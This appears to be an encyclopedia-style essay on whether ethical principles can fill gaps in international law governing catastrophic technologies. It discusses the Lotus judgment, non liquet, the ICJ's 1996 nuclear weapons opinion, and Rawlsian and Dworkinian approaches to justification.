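# Whether ethical principles can fill gaps in international law on technologies that could cause a catastrophe

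## International law, ethics and the problem of gaps

International law is the body of rules that binds states in their dealings with one another, on matters such as borders, trade, the sea and the conduct of war. With no world parliament to enact these rules, states make them themselves, mostly by agreement, and a state that does not agree is often not bound by them. States have made no binding rules, or only loose ones, for several technologies that could kill a large part of humanity. Philosophers, lawyers and scientists have therefore turned to ethics for the missing standards. Whether ethics can supply them depends first on what counts as law and what counts as a gap.

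### How states make law

Lawyers usually start from Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states. The article, which a committee of jurists first drafted in 1920 for an earlier court, names three main sources of law: treaties, custom, and "the general principles of law recognized by civilized nations". Court decisions and scholars' writings are only aids for working out what the rules are.

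In principle, a treaty binds only the states that join it. Crawford (2019), in *Brownlie's Principles of Public International Law*, therefore describes treaties as a source of obligation but not, as such, a source of general rules. A government that wants to keep a weapon or run a risky experiment can decline to join.

Customary international law can bind even states that have not signed a relevant treaty. It consists of unwritten rules, which arise when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that behaviour as law. Ships exchange ceremonial salutes at sea, for example, but they do so out of courtesy, so the practice creates no legal duty. The 1925 Geneva Protocol is a treaty against using chemical and biological agents in war, and its ban now applies to every state as custom, as Rhodes and Kemp (2024) point out in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, a survey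 first published in 2019.

A state that objects clearly and persistently while a customary rule is forming is not bound by it, but this exemption can put the state at a disadvantage. The United States and Japan kept a territorial sea of three nautical miles after most states had moved to twelve. According to Crawford, they could neither invoke the new limit for themselves nor hold other states to the old one.

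Customary law also used to form slowly. In a 1960 case about access to Portuguese enclaves in India, the Court relied on practice going back more than 125 years. In *The International Court of Justice and unwritten sources of international law*, Yusuf (2019), speaking as the Court's president, said that custom is "no longer necessarily a slow process" and dated the change to the Court's 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf. But that judgment also requires practice that is "both extensive and virtually uniform", including the practice of the states that the rule specially affects. For a technology that two or three countries possess and nobody has used, there may be almost no practice to examine.

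General principles of law, the remaining source, include good faith and the rule that nobody may judge their own case. Lawyers disagree about how to identify them. Textbooks routinely describe them as gap-fillers, and Wang traces the history of this description in *The Origins and Operation of the General Principles of Law*. Yet according to Yusuf, neither the present Court nor its predecessor has ever explicitly based a decision on the clause of Article 38 that lists these principles.

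States and international organisations also adopt declarations, recommendations and guidelines that create no legal obligation, known as soft law. In 2019, for example, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, adopted recommendations on artificial intelligence under which developers should provide safeguards "appropriate to the context". Soft law is attractive because states can agree on it quickly. The OECD's expert group had begun work only the year before. Soft law can also gain legal weight later, since a UN General Assembly resolution, though not formally binding, may serve as evidence of a customary rule.

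Some philosophers doubt that international law is really law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* traces this doubt to the lack of central enforcement and the role of state consent. Governments nevertheless act as though it is law. They accuse each other of breaking its rules and defend themselves by arguing about what those rules are.

### Moral principles and legal rules

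An ethical principle is a general standard of right conduct that people defend by moral argument. Its authority depends on the reasons for it, whether or not any state has agreed to it. A legal rule is valid because of how it was made, so a treaty binds the states that ratified it even in the eyes of someone who rejects every reason behind it.

A standard can be both an ethical principle and a legal rule, as human rights are. Voeneky (2018), in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks*, asks whether legally binding human rights could be a foundation for governing the dangers of new technology, and criticizes the debate for neglecting them. This proposal has an advantage over most ethical ones because the moral standard it relies on is already law for many states.

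The International Court of Justice (1966) held that, as a court of law, it could take account of moral principles only where they had "a sufficient expression in legal form". The case concerned South West Africa, now Namibia, which the League of Nations had entrusted to South Africa after the First World War under a mandate, as a "sacred trust of civilization". Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued over South Africa's conduct there. Part of their argument was that humanitarian considerations are enough on their own to create legal rights and duties. The Court rejected this, reasoning that such considerations might inspire rules of law but were not themselves rules. The sacred trust had been given legal form through the mandates system, so it created only the rights set out in the relevant texts.

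The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the case. The outcome angered many newly independent states. Still, later events fit the Court's account of how morality enters law, because the moral demand for self-determination had acquired a legal form by 1971. In its opinion that year on the same territory, the Court relied on self-determination and treated a 1960 General Assembly resolution as an important stage in the development of that right.

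### What counts as a gap

People use the word "gap" for three rather different situations.

One kind of gap is a case for which a system of norms provides no solution, according to Rodríguez, who simplifies a definition by the legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin. Solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, comes close to being such a gap. Rhodes and Kemp put it among the issues that international governance largely or completely neglects, although a lawyer could still ask whether some general duty to prevent harm abroad covers it.

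Sometimes a rule exists but is too vague to decide a case. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, but states interpret that permission differently, for instance on riot control agents and on chemicals that incapacitate people. The convention may therefore not settle whether a police force can use an incapacitating gas.

Sometimes the rule is clear but the result seems morally unacceptable. On the International Court of Justice's reading of the mandate, nobody might have a legal claim to make South Africa perform it. One argument was that this could not be right. The Court answered that if the rights did not exist, one had to accept the consequences, and that inventing rights to avoid them would be "an essentially legislative task".

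*Silence in International Law* (Quane, 2014) reports a finer classification by the French jurist Lucien Siorat, who counted five deficiencies in the law, including obscure rules, accidental omissions and rules that the parties find unsatisfactory. The most important distinction is between the first two of these and the third. Where a rule is missing or vague, there is a gap in the strict sense, because binding law leaves the question open and whoever decides it has to draw on something outside that law. Where the parties are merely dissatisfied with a rule, the law already contains an answer, and an ethical principle can only replace it.

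There may be excellent reasons to change the law. But calling the change gap-filling presents a reform as a completion of existing law, and skips both the argument that the law should change and the procedure for changing it. In 1966 the International Court of Justice worried about this kind of appeal to the moral idea behind a legal regime. It thought that if new duties could be derived directly from the idea, the process would have "no natural limit".

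It is not always clear whether the law leaves a question open or answers it in a way that critics dislike. Guastini (2020) argues in *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin* that one cannot tell without first interpreting the law. The Biological Weapons Convention illustrates his point, since it does not prohibit work on dangerous agents for protective and other peaceful purposes. Suppose a laboratory makes a virus more transmissible to study vaccines. If the peaceful-purposes provision permits this work, the law already settles the question, and a critic who objects is asking for reform. If the provision only marks where the treaty's prohibition ends, the critic may be pointing to a real gap.

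A judge applying Article 38 at a given moment will find more gaps than a diplomat who also draws on soft law, a distinction that Quane takes from the lawyer Maurice Mendelson.

Quane reports a deeper objection from Jörg Kammerhofer. Calling the absence of a rule a gap *in the law* assumes that the law ought to have governed the matter, and that assumption needs an outside standard such as natural law, meaning moral principles that hold whether or not any legislator has adopted them. If Kammerhofer is right, identifying a gap already relies on ethics, before anyone tries to fill it. One can avoid this by using "gap" to mean only that the law gives no determinate answer, without implying that it should. It is then easier to show that a gap exists, but filling it requires a separate argument.

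### Catastrophic and existential risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to humanity on a worldwide scale. Writers call it existential if it could cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss, but they set different thresholds. Rhodes and Kemp consider a risk globally catastrophic if it could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people, and existential if it could lead to extinction or drastically and permanently curtail progress. Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies Through International Law*, extends existential harm to severe, permanent damage to the Earth, with extinction as one possible form. Voeneky looks at dangers that threaten all human beings or a majority of them. A pandemic that killed a fifth of humanity would meet Rhodes and Kemp's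 threshold for a global catastrophe but fall well short of a majority.

Voeneky also restricts the inquiry to risks that arise from scientific and technical progress, because people create these risks and are therefore responsible for them. The same reasoning applies to any question about legal duties, since a natural hazard such as an asteroid has no duties to violate.

### Why new technologies expose gaps

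The standard explanation for these gaps is that technology speeds up while law-making moves slowly or stalls. Schwamborn (2024), in *The Responsibility to and for Progress in International Law*, uses the common term "pacing problem". He found no comprehensive treaty on artificial intelligence or on emerging technologies in general.

Legislators have to keep up with new technologies and also guess their effects. Experts cannot reliably predict the long-term effects of their own field, let alone those of interactions between AI and genetics, and governments disagree about which of the predicted effects would be good. Governments may therefore regulate too little or too much. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because of a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. *The source of unexplored opportunities or an unpredictable risk factor?* (2021) explains that policy can steer a technology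 in its early stage, when nobody knows its effects, but that the technology is too embedded to steer by the time those effects are clear.

Gaps also arise because states tend to write treaties about dangers they already know. They add protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons one category at a time, such as blinding lasers. The International Telecommunication Union has a mandate over telecommunications, and extending it to AI would take some legal ingenuity and a great deal of political goodwill. Wilson concluded that bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI do not fit neatly into existing regimes, which leaves each country "more or less free" to develop them without practical safeguards. But states can draft treaties that also cover dangers they do not yet know. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons define what they prohibit by its purpose, and their parties have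 repeatedly affirmed that they apply to new scientific developments in the relevant fields.

That points to a less forgiving explanation, that rules are missing because states lack the political will to make them. States regulate new technology when they want to. In 2017 and 2018 they amended the technical regulations under a 1958 UN agreement on vehicles to cover automated steering and braking. The railway and the telegraph must have seemed at least as disruptive in their day, and Schwamborn describes how states responded with national safety rules and new international organisations. But states disagreed about autonomous weapons. Austria wanted a ban, while Russia and the United States stressed the weapons' advantages. A group of government experts began meeting in Geneva in 2017 and had affirmed some guiding principles by the end of its 2019 session, but states had not agreed on a treaty.

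The political-will view seems clearly right about weapons but is less convincing as a general account. States could watch railways and cars in operation, and every government gained from common standards on them. A technology whose worst outcome has never happened has neither advantage, and a government may hesitate over it in good faith.

The role of an ethical principle depends on why the gap exists. If states have not yet addressed a matter, the principle can serve as a stopgap. If they considered a rule and declined to make it, invoking the principle means asking them to accept what they have already refused. Siorat drew a similar distinction between accidental and intended silence in the law, and thought that when the silence was intended, a court had to declare that the law does not resolve the question.

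### Three claims about what ethics can do

The claim that ethics can fill a gap in international law can mean three things, each requiring a very different defense.

The boldest claim is that ethical principles bind states as law by themselves, without any basis in a treaty, custom or general principle of law. The International Court of Justice rejected this in 1966. Even Judge Tanaka, who dissented in that case and wanted human rights to have legal force, tied them to the general principles in Article 38 of the Court's Statute, where he saw an element of natural law. Defenders of the claim have to explain how a state can owe a legal duty it never accepted in any form, and who decides what that duty requires when moral views conflict. Showing that a government has a moral duty to stop a dangerous programme does not establish a legal one, since the government's critics and its lawyers could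 agree on the moral duty and still disagree about the law.

A more modest claim is that ethical principles guide the interpretation of existing law, especially where a rule is vague. If a text supports two readings, a moral consideration may favour one of them. The Court's remark that humanitarian considerations can inspire legal rules leaves some room for this. The risk is that an interpreter who dislikes a clear rule will treat it as vague in order to change its meaning.

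The claim that ethical principles give states reasons to make new law is the easiest to defend, because it does not depend on what the law now contains. It applies to missing rules and vague ones, and it is also the candid way to deal with a rule that one finds morally unacceptable. Its practical weakness is that a reason to make law creates no legal duty until states act on it. Where states left a matter open on purpose, the governments that would have to act are the ones that already chose not to.

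## What follows when no rule applies

Lawyers disagree about whether a government may use a dangerous technology when states have not yet made a rule about it. Some say it may, because states are free to do whatever international law does not prohibit. Others say that the law has no answer and that a court should admit this, in a finding called non liquet (Latin for "it is not clear"). A third group thinks the law always has an answer, because a judge who finds no existing rule must work one out.

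The role of ethics depends on how the law treats cases that no rule covers. If states are legally free to act, anyone invoking an ethical principle has to argue against a freedom states already hold. If the law has no answer, the principle doesn't conflict with the law, but it gains no legal force either. If judges must fill the gap, moral arguments may enter the law through their reasoning.

### The Lotus judgment

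The idea that states are free to act unless a rule stops them is called the Lotus principle, after a French mail steamer. On 2 August 1926, the Lotus collided with a Turkish collier, the Boz-Kourt, on the high seas off Lesbos, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the police arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

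France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule giving it jurisdiction over a French officer on a French ship. Turkey replied that it could prosecute him as long as no rule forbade it. In 1927 the judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The Court reasoned that the rules that bind states come from their own free will and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed".

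Most of the judgment is narrower than that sentence. France and Turkey had asked which principles of international law, if any, Turkey had violated, so the judges were looking for a prohibition, although they added that the nature of international law called for the same approach. Their remark that states keep "a wide measure of discretion" concerned how far a state may apply its own laws, in its own courts, to events abroad. They stated the opposite default for exercising power on another state's territory, which a state may not do unless a rule permits it.

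The outcome did not depend on the presumption of freedom either. The Court also considered the opposing view, that criminal jurisdiction stops at the border unless a special rule extends it, and concluded that even on that view it would have to look for a rule prohibiting this prosecution. It also had an ordinary ground for Turkey's jurisdiction, because the collision had its effects on a Turkish ship and the law treated a ship on the high seas like the territory of its flag state.

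Still, the broad reading dates from the case itself. Judge Loder, dissenting, understood the majority to accept that "every door is open" unless treaty or custom closes it, and he thought this contrary to the spirit of international law, which rests on general consensus. In 1958 states adopted a treaty that reversed the judgment's result for collisions, allowing only the ship's flag state and the officer's own state to prosecute. Serdy (2026) reports that the judgment now meets "near-universal disapproval".

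The Lotus principle therefore rests less on the case than on a general argument from consent. If only rules that states accept can bind them, a state needs no permission for an act that no such rule covers. This argument is respectable, but it shows only that other states have no legal complaint about the act. They remain equally free to oppose it by any lawful means, such as ending aid or trade.

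### Whether the law can run out

Hersch Lauterpacht, a lawyer who later sat on the International Court of Justice, was the best-known defender of the view that international law is a complete legal order. In *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933), he argued that a court may never refuse to decide a case for lack of applicable law. Tribunals had consistently decided the disputes before them, and he took this practice as evidence of a legal principle. National judges must decide cases even when no statute applies, and he saw no reason to expect less of international judges. If international judges could refuse such cases, a government could escape any awkward case by calling the matter unregulated. Lauterpacht argued that where no specific rule exists, judges can still reach a decision using general principles and analogies.

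Julius Stone answered him in 1959. *Declaration of Judge Vereshchetin* (1996) quotes Stone's view that the supposed ban on non liquet "may not be fully sustained by any evidence yet offered". Stone's deeper worry was that if judges must decide every case, they must make law where none exists. Whether they should have that power over states is a political question, and calling the law "complete" hides it. Decided cases are also weaker evidence than they look, because states mostly choose which disputes to submit and may keep the least regulated ones away from judges.

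The failure of a 1907 convention supports Stone. It would have created an international court to hear cases about ships captured in war, and told the court to apply "the general principles of justice and equity" where no generally recognised rule existed. Too few states ratified the convention, with Britain notably reluctant, and the court was never created. In *Article 38*, Pellet and Müller (2019) attribute the failure mainly to the imprecision of the rules the court was to apply. States were unwilling to give judges broad power to fill gaps, at least in a field as sensitive as naval war.

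*Judicial Legislation, Not Lawmaking* (Naderi, 2025) argues that the International Court of Justice has the power to reinterpret existing law to meet new conditions, but not to create new law. This distinction works well when a rule is vague, but when there is no rule, there is nothing to reinterpret. The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg, whose view Naderi rejects, seems more candid in saying that the judge must then make one.

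Logic alone cannot settle what follows when no rule applies. The maxim that whatever is not prohibited is permitted would close every gap, but so would its reverse, that whatever is not permitted is prohibited, and a legal system might contain neither. One has to look to treaties and state practice to determine which of these describes international law. The debate had come to look academic before the International Court of Justice revived it, according to *The 1996 Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion and Non Liquet in International Law* (2008). Prosper Weil and Daniel Bodansky were among the scholars who returned to non liquet in the next few years.

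### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted under international law". An advisory opinion gives legal advice to a UN body and does not settle a dispute between states. The question originated in the World Court Project, a campaign by lawyers', physicians' and peace organisations. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) recounts the campaign's history. Twenty-eight states sent the Court written statements on the question.

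Some states objected to the word "permitted" in the question put to the International Court of Justice. They said it implied that a state needs authorisation to use a weapon, whereas under the Lotus principle it needs only the absence of a prohibition. The Court's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) largely avoids this argument. The nuclear powers taking part had accepted, or at least not disputed, that the law of armed conflict restricts them, so the Court saw little practical significance in whether the default was permission or prohibition. It did observe that no rule makes the legality of a weapon depend on specific authorisation, and that states outlaw weapons by prohibiting them.

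The Court then looked for such a prohibition in treaties. It rejected some states' argument that the 1899, 1907 and 1925 bans on poison and poisonous gas covered nuclear weapons, because governments had always understood those texts to mean weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. Governments had outlawed biological and chemical weapons by dedicated conventions but had agreed only partial limits on nuclear weapons, such as the treaties establishing nuclear-free zones in Latin America and the South Pacific. Even under those treaties, the nuclear powers had reserved a right to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, and no party had objected. The Court thought that the existing treaties might foreshadow a general ban but did not amount to one.

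Custom did not settle the question either. No state had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and opponents of the weapons saw this restraint as evidence of a legal duty. States that relied on deterrence replied that the circumstances that might justify use had fortunately never arisen. France had made a similar argument to the opponents' in the Lotus case, pointing out that other countries rarely prosecuted foreign officers after collisions. The judges answered that abstaining contributes to custom only when states abstain because they believe they must. In 1996 the Court found states too deeply divided over nuclear weapons to show such a belief. General Assembly resolutions had declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal since 1961, but many states had voted against several of them or abstained.

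That left the general law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilians, weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, and unnecessary suffering among soldiers. The Court held that these rules apply to nuclear weapons, even though most of them are older, and cited the Martens clause in support. It described the use of nuclear weapons as "scarcely reconcilable" with the rules. But Britain had argued that a low-yield weapon fired at warships on the high seas might kill comparatively few civilians. The Court noted that no state defending limited use had specified when it would be justified or whether it would tend to escalate. It felt unable to endorse either the view that limited use could be legal or the view that every use is illegal.

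The International Court of Justice found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But in view of the current law and the facts at its disposal, it could not "conclude definitively" whether their threat or use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, in which a state's very survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph of the opinion, which passed on President Bedjaoui's casting vote. They agreed unanimously that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that no rule comprehensively prohibits them as such.

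The judges disagreed less about the weapons themselves than the tie suggests. *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* points out that three of the dissenters voted against the finding because they wanted a stronger condemnation. One of them wrote in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* that the existing law was "sufficiently clear and precise" for a definitive finding. Counting those three, ten of the fourteen judges regarded the use of nuclear weapons as at least generally unlawful.

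The case is an unusual example of a gap because plenty of law applied, but humanitarian law conflicted with the right of self-defence, which was backed by decades of deterrence. *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* called this "a titanic tension between State practice and legal principle". Some facts were also uncertain, such as whether a limited nuclear strike would stay limited.

### Whether the Court should have answered

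Higgins (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, thought the Court should have decided the central issue. It had rejected the complaint that answering would require it to legislate, but then declined to answer on that issue because the law was uncertain. Such a refusal, called a non liquet, was "no part of the Court's jurisprudence", she wrote. When the Court had refused to answer in earlier cases, its reasons had been propriety or defects of procedure. She thought neither broadly worded principles nor conflicting norms justified a refusal. Judges are expected to apply broad principles to particular situations, and they routinely decide which norm prevails in a case, such as when the ban on force conflicts with the right to self-defence.

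She also sketched the analysis she thought the Court had skipped. Even a legitimate military target may not be attacked if the civilian losses would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. She reasoned that a nuclear strike could meet this test only if the advantage concerned the survival of a state, or sparing its population vast and severe suffering, and if there were no other way to eliminate the target.

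Vereshchetin voted for the disputed paragraph and defended its "grey area". He argued that the General Assembly had asked for a statement of the law as it stood, and that the same states that urged the Court to be bold had also insisted that it should not legislate. States had always banned weapons of mass destruction by treaty, he said, and a general prohibition deduced by judges might have little authority on a matter that divided states so fundamentally. He cited Lauterpacht's concession that apparent indecision in an advisory opinion can be preferable to "a deceptive clarity". Vereshchetin compared the total ban to a building left unfinished because a sizeable number of its builders were unwilling, even though the materials were available.

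Vereshchetin shows why the Court should not have invented a total ban, but Higgins was not asking for one. She wanted the Court to apply existing tests to the extreme case and state the result, which is interpretation on almost any account. Her argument is stronger on that point. Vereshchetin's is more persuasive for a technology on which the law contains no usable test, because a court could then reach an answer only by making new law.

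The Court's refusal to answer also left open what states could do in the meantime. *Separate Opinion of Judge Guillaume* (1996) relies on the Lotus judgment to conclude that, if the law is silent, "States remain free to act as they intend", and reads the Court as implicitly recognising that deterrence is lawful. *Declaration of President Bedjaoui* (1996) denies that the paragraph in which the Court declined to answer, which Bedjaoui's vote had carried, grants any such freedom. He argued that the Lotus judgment came from a time when international society had few institutions, and concerned a much less important question.

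Shahabuddeen (1996) argued in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* that a non liquet was impossible in such a case. If states may do whatever no rule prohibits, then they may use nuclear weapons when the law is silent, and if they need authorisation, they may not. This assumes that international law contains one of these two defaults, which a defender of non liquet can deny. The argument does, however, accurately describe how people read the Court's opinion. Guillaume and Bedjaoui each supplied a default that the Court had left out, and they reached opposite conclusions from the same paragraph.

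### What each default costs

A mistaken default rule for ship collisions does limited harm. France claimed 6,000 Turkish pounds for the lieutenant's treatment, and states later changed the rule by treaty. After a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, there may be nobody left to pay or claim compensation.

If states may do anything that international law does not prohibit, the burden of a gap in the law falls on the people who could be harmed. The state that wants to act does not have to persuade anyone, so those at risk, many of them in countries with no say in the decision, must obtain a prohibition that binds a state with strong reasons to resist it. The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons shows how hard this is. A large majority in the General Assembly had called year after year for a convention against any use of nuclear weapons, but no customary ban emerged because other states continued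 to rely on deterrence.

Shahabuddeen proposed several ways to avoid this result, most of which leave the Lotus principle intact. He argued that self-defence could not justify an act that could end humanity, because the act would destroy neutral states too. Such an act would also contradict the UN Charter's unstated assumption that civilisation will continue. His most interesting argument is that a state's sovereign rights cannot include a right to wipe out every other state, which he inferred from the Lotus judges' description of states as "co-existing independent communities". If a court rejected these arguments, he suggested, it could still limit the Lotus principle to less drastic acts and require authorisation for any act that might annihilate mankind.

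The argument from sovereignty is attractive because it relies on what it means to be one state among others, and needs no contested moral theory. But a catastrophe that killed a tenth of the world's population would probably leave most states in existence, and with them the framework that Shahabuddeen wanted to protect. For disasters of that size, his point about harm to neutral countries is the stronger argument.

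Prohibition as the default also creates problems. A government that dislikes a rival's technology could block it by refusing to consent to a rule permitting it. Someone also has to decide which acts are dangerous enough to need permission. Shahabuddeen considered it sufficient that every use of a nuclear weapon carries some risk of annihilation, greater in some cases than in others. If a court applied that test to virus research or advanced AI, opponents could call much useful work unlawful because of a remote scenario, including some work that might have prevented a disaster.

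A default of prohibition is hardest to defend when a state faces destruction. Guillaume argued that no legal system could deprive its subjects of the right to defend their own existence. Bedjaoui answered that using nuclear weapons to save one state might lead to escalation that endangers all of mankind, and that it would be "quite foolhardy" to put the state first without hesitation. His answer seems right about large nuclear exchanges, where the supposed defence threatens many people outside the conflict. It is less decisive for an isolated strike at sea, if escalation could be avoided.

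The risk of irreversible harm on this scale is a good reason not to let states do whatever no rule forbids. But prohibiting dangerous technologies by default would still require states' consent, because they would have to agree on a threshold of danger and on a body to apply it.

### Courts, governments and treaty conferences

Much of the debate about non liquet concerns judges, but a gap is a different problem for a court than for a government or a treaty conference. A court has to deal with the question before it and may use only legal materials. In a dispute between two states, refusing to answer favors the respondent, because the claimant gets nothing and the respondent can continue as before. In an advisory opinion, by contrast, the court can report a gap to the body that asked, which may be more useful if that body can promote a treaty. Shahabuddeen objected that the law is the same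 in both kinds of proceeding. He was right, but calling the law unclear has different consequences in each.

A government cannot return a non liquet, because its programme will either go ahead or not, even if its lawyers report that the law is uncertain. But a government usually needs no legal rule to hold back. An ethical principle can be reason enough, and ministers can adopt it as policy without pretending that the law requires it. However, such a policy binds no other country, and the next government can drop it. By the reasoning of the Lotus judges, it will not contribute to customary international law unless the government says that it regards its restraint as a duty.

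Delegates at a treaty conference can write the missing rule, provided that the relevant states attend and agree. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that there is an obligation to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion. A UN conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, with 122 states voting in favour, but the nuclear-armed states had stayed away from the negotiations.

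## Justifying ethical principles to states that disagree

Suppose a government plans to release a self-spreading virus that would vaccinate wild animals against a disease. A neighbouring country objects that the virus could mutate and infect people. No treaty clearly covers the release, so the neighbour appeals to the ethical principle that no one may impose an irreversible risk on people who have no say in it. The government might reply that the principle is wrong, or that even if the principle is right, the government never accepted it.

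Answering the first reply requires moral reasons for the principle. Answering the second requires explaining why a state should be held to a standard it has not accepted, and moral reasons alone may not explain that. For example, a person can be right about how a neighboring family should raise its children without having any authority over that family.

Human rights show that a principle can be justified without being reliably enforced. *Sind Menschenrechte moralische oder juridische Rechte?* (Engi, 2012) describes them as moral rights that are only gradually gaining legal force at the global level. The moral case for them is the same everywhere, but European states have courts to enforce them, while enforcement elsewhere has large gaps.

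### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers usually approach the first task with a method that John Rawls named reflective equilibrium in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). They start with judgements about particular cases, made calmly and without a stake in the result, and look for a principle that accounts for them. They then test the principle on new cases. Where it conflicts with a judgement, they revise whichever seems less secure given everything else they believe. The process ends when the principle and the judgements agree, though a new case can always reopen it.

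The principle about irreversible risk is initially plausible. Most people would judge that the United States, Britain and France acted wrongly when they tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific, Australia and Algeria without the agreement of the people living nearby. The principle explains why a test would have been wrong even if, by luck, it had harmed nobody.

A literal reading of the principle causes problems in other cases. Every airline imposes a tiny risk of death, which is irreversible, on the people under its flight paths. Infants and future generations have no say in anything, so the principle would forbid almost every large project. A state with one day left to deflect an asteroid should surely act without holding consultations first.

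A defender can repair the principle that people put at risk should have a say by limiting it to serious risks of mass harm, letting representatives speak for people who cannot speak for themselves, and exempting emergency measures that protect the people at risk. Decision rules under uncertainty would have to determine how small a chance still counts as serious. These changes make the principle clumsier but much easier to defend. They still do not settle whether "a say" means a hearing or a veto. A veto would let one hostile government block a useful vaccine, while a hearing would let the government releasing the vaccine go ahead despite objections.

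Reflective equilibrium can improve a principle a good deal, but the result depends on the judgements a person starts from. Someone who starts from the judgement that a government owes far more to its own citizens than to foreigners can follow the same method and reach a different principle without making any mistake. A state may therefore be justified in believing its principle, but this gives a state that disagrees no reason to defer to it.

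### Agreement for different reasons

Rawls later considered how people with incompatible religions and philosophies could share principles of justice. He proposed an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the same principle for its own moral reasons. One first states the principle without relying on any group's doctrine, then asks whether each group could endorse it on the basis of its own doctrine. Rawls thought this more stable than a truce, because groups that support a principle on moral grounds will not abandon it once they are strong enough to do so. He developed the idea for citizens of a liberal democracy. For relations between peoples, he proposed a shorter list of principles that he thought some non-liberal societies could also accept.

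Many traditions could support some version of the principle about irreversible risk. A Kantian may object to treating people as though their agreement did not matter. A utilitarian may point out that decision-makers tend to neglect harm to those who cannot complain. In *Customary International Law*, Lepard (2018) finds the idea of human unity in the Bhagavad Gita and in ubuntu, an African ethic that regards people as family. Even a government that cares mainly about sovereignty may regard a risk created abroad as interference.

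But that last government will probably take "people who have no say" to mean states that have no say. It will not agree that anyone must consult its own citizens. The principle that all these views share is therefore weaker than the repaired one, and requires only that governments consult other governments.

A nuclear-armed state might reject even this, because deterrence exposes other countries to a risk they did not choose. Rawls counted only reasonable doctrines, so a philosopher could dismiss the objection, perhaps fairly, as a defence of privilege. But someone would have to decide which objections are unreasonable, and they would still need to persuade the state whose objection they dismissed.

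The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a less demanding kind of agreement, which he called incompletely theorised. People agree on a particular rule or decision without settling the reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the standard example. The philosopher Jacques Maritain liked to retell a remark from a UNESCO meeting, that the participants agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

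*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends that AI policy researchers agree on practical measures even when they disagree about the reasons for them. Stix and Maas had two groups in mind, one concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and the other with far more capable future systems. Both could support stricter norms on publishing research that is open to misuse, though one worries about crime and disinformation and the other about the eventual spread of very advanced AI. Stix and Maas think the method suits urgent practical problems on which theoretical disagreement looks intractable. Rival governments are a much harder case, because they have more opposed interests than researchers in one field. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is better evidence that governments can agree in this way, but they adopted it as a non-binding declaration.

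In the vaccine case, the two governments would stop arguing about the principle and might instead agree that anyone planning to release a self-spreading organism must notify neighbouring states six months ahead and share the safety data. One might sign out of concern for future generations and the other for fear of compensation claims.

The agreement has to be this specific. Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that names its safety tests, which changes what developers do, with a shared commitment to "responsible AI development", which may only hide the disagreement. By that standard, the principle about irreversible risk is too vague to be what the parties agree on.

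Leaving the reasons for an agreement unsettled is a serious drawback for filling gaps. Principles are attractive because they extend to cases that nobody foresaw. States cannot work out what to do about solar geoengineering from an agreement on notice periods for vaccines, because the parties never settled why giving notice was right. Stix and Maas themselves call such agreements a stopgap and warn that they may break down suddenly when circumstances change.

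### Dworkin's imagined court

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin dealt directly with the second task. In his earlier work on national law, he had argued that a proposed legal principle must fit existing rules and decisions well enough to count as an interpretation of them. If several principles fit, judges should prefer the one that gives the best moral justification for those rules and decisions as a whole. *A New Philosophy for International Law* (Dworkin, 2013), published posthumously, extends this approach to relations between states.

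Dworkin rejected the view that international law binds states because they consent to it. Custom also binds states that never consented, and the idea that states create custom by accepting something as law is circular, since they need some standard for deciding what to accept. Even with treaties, it isn't obvious why people should suffer a serious disadvantage today because politicians chosen by entirely different people signed a document generations ago. Some deeper moral principle must explain why agreements bind, as one must for promises, and that principle may also support duties a state hasn't agreed to.

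This argument is stronger against custom than against treaties. Consent may need a deeper explanation, but a treaty, as a treaty, still seems to bind only states that have signed it.

Dworkin still needed a way to tell legal duties from other moral ones. He asked what a court should enforce if it had jurisdiction over every state and effective sanctions. He admitted that such a court was "fantasy upon fantasy", but imagining it helped him draw the distinction, since a court has no right to enforce every standard of decency or wisdom. His answer relied on two principles. First, states have a duty to reduce the dangers of a world of unrestricted sovereignty. These include states failing to cooperate against environmental and medical disasters, and people being excluded from decisions that affect them. Second, under a principle he called salience, since there are many ways to reduce these dangers,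 states should generally join the one that has already attracted wide support, if its general adoption would make the international order more legitimate.

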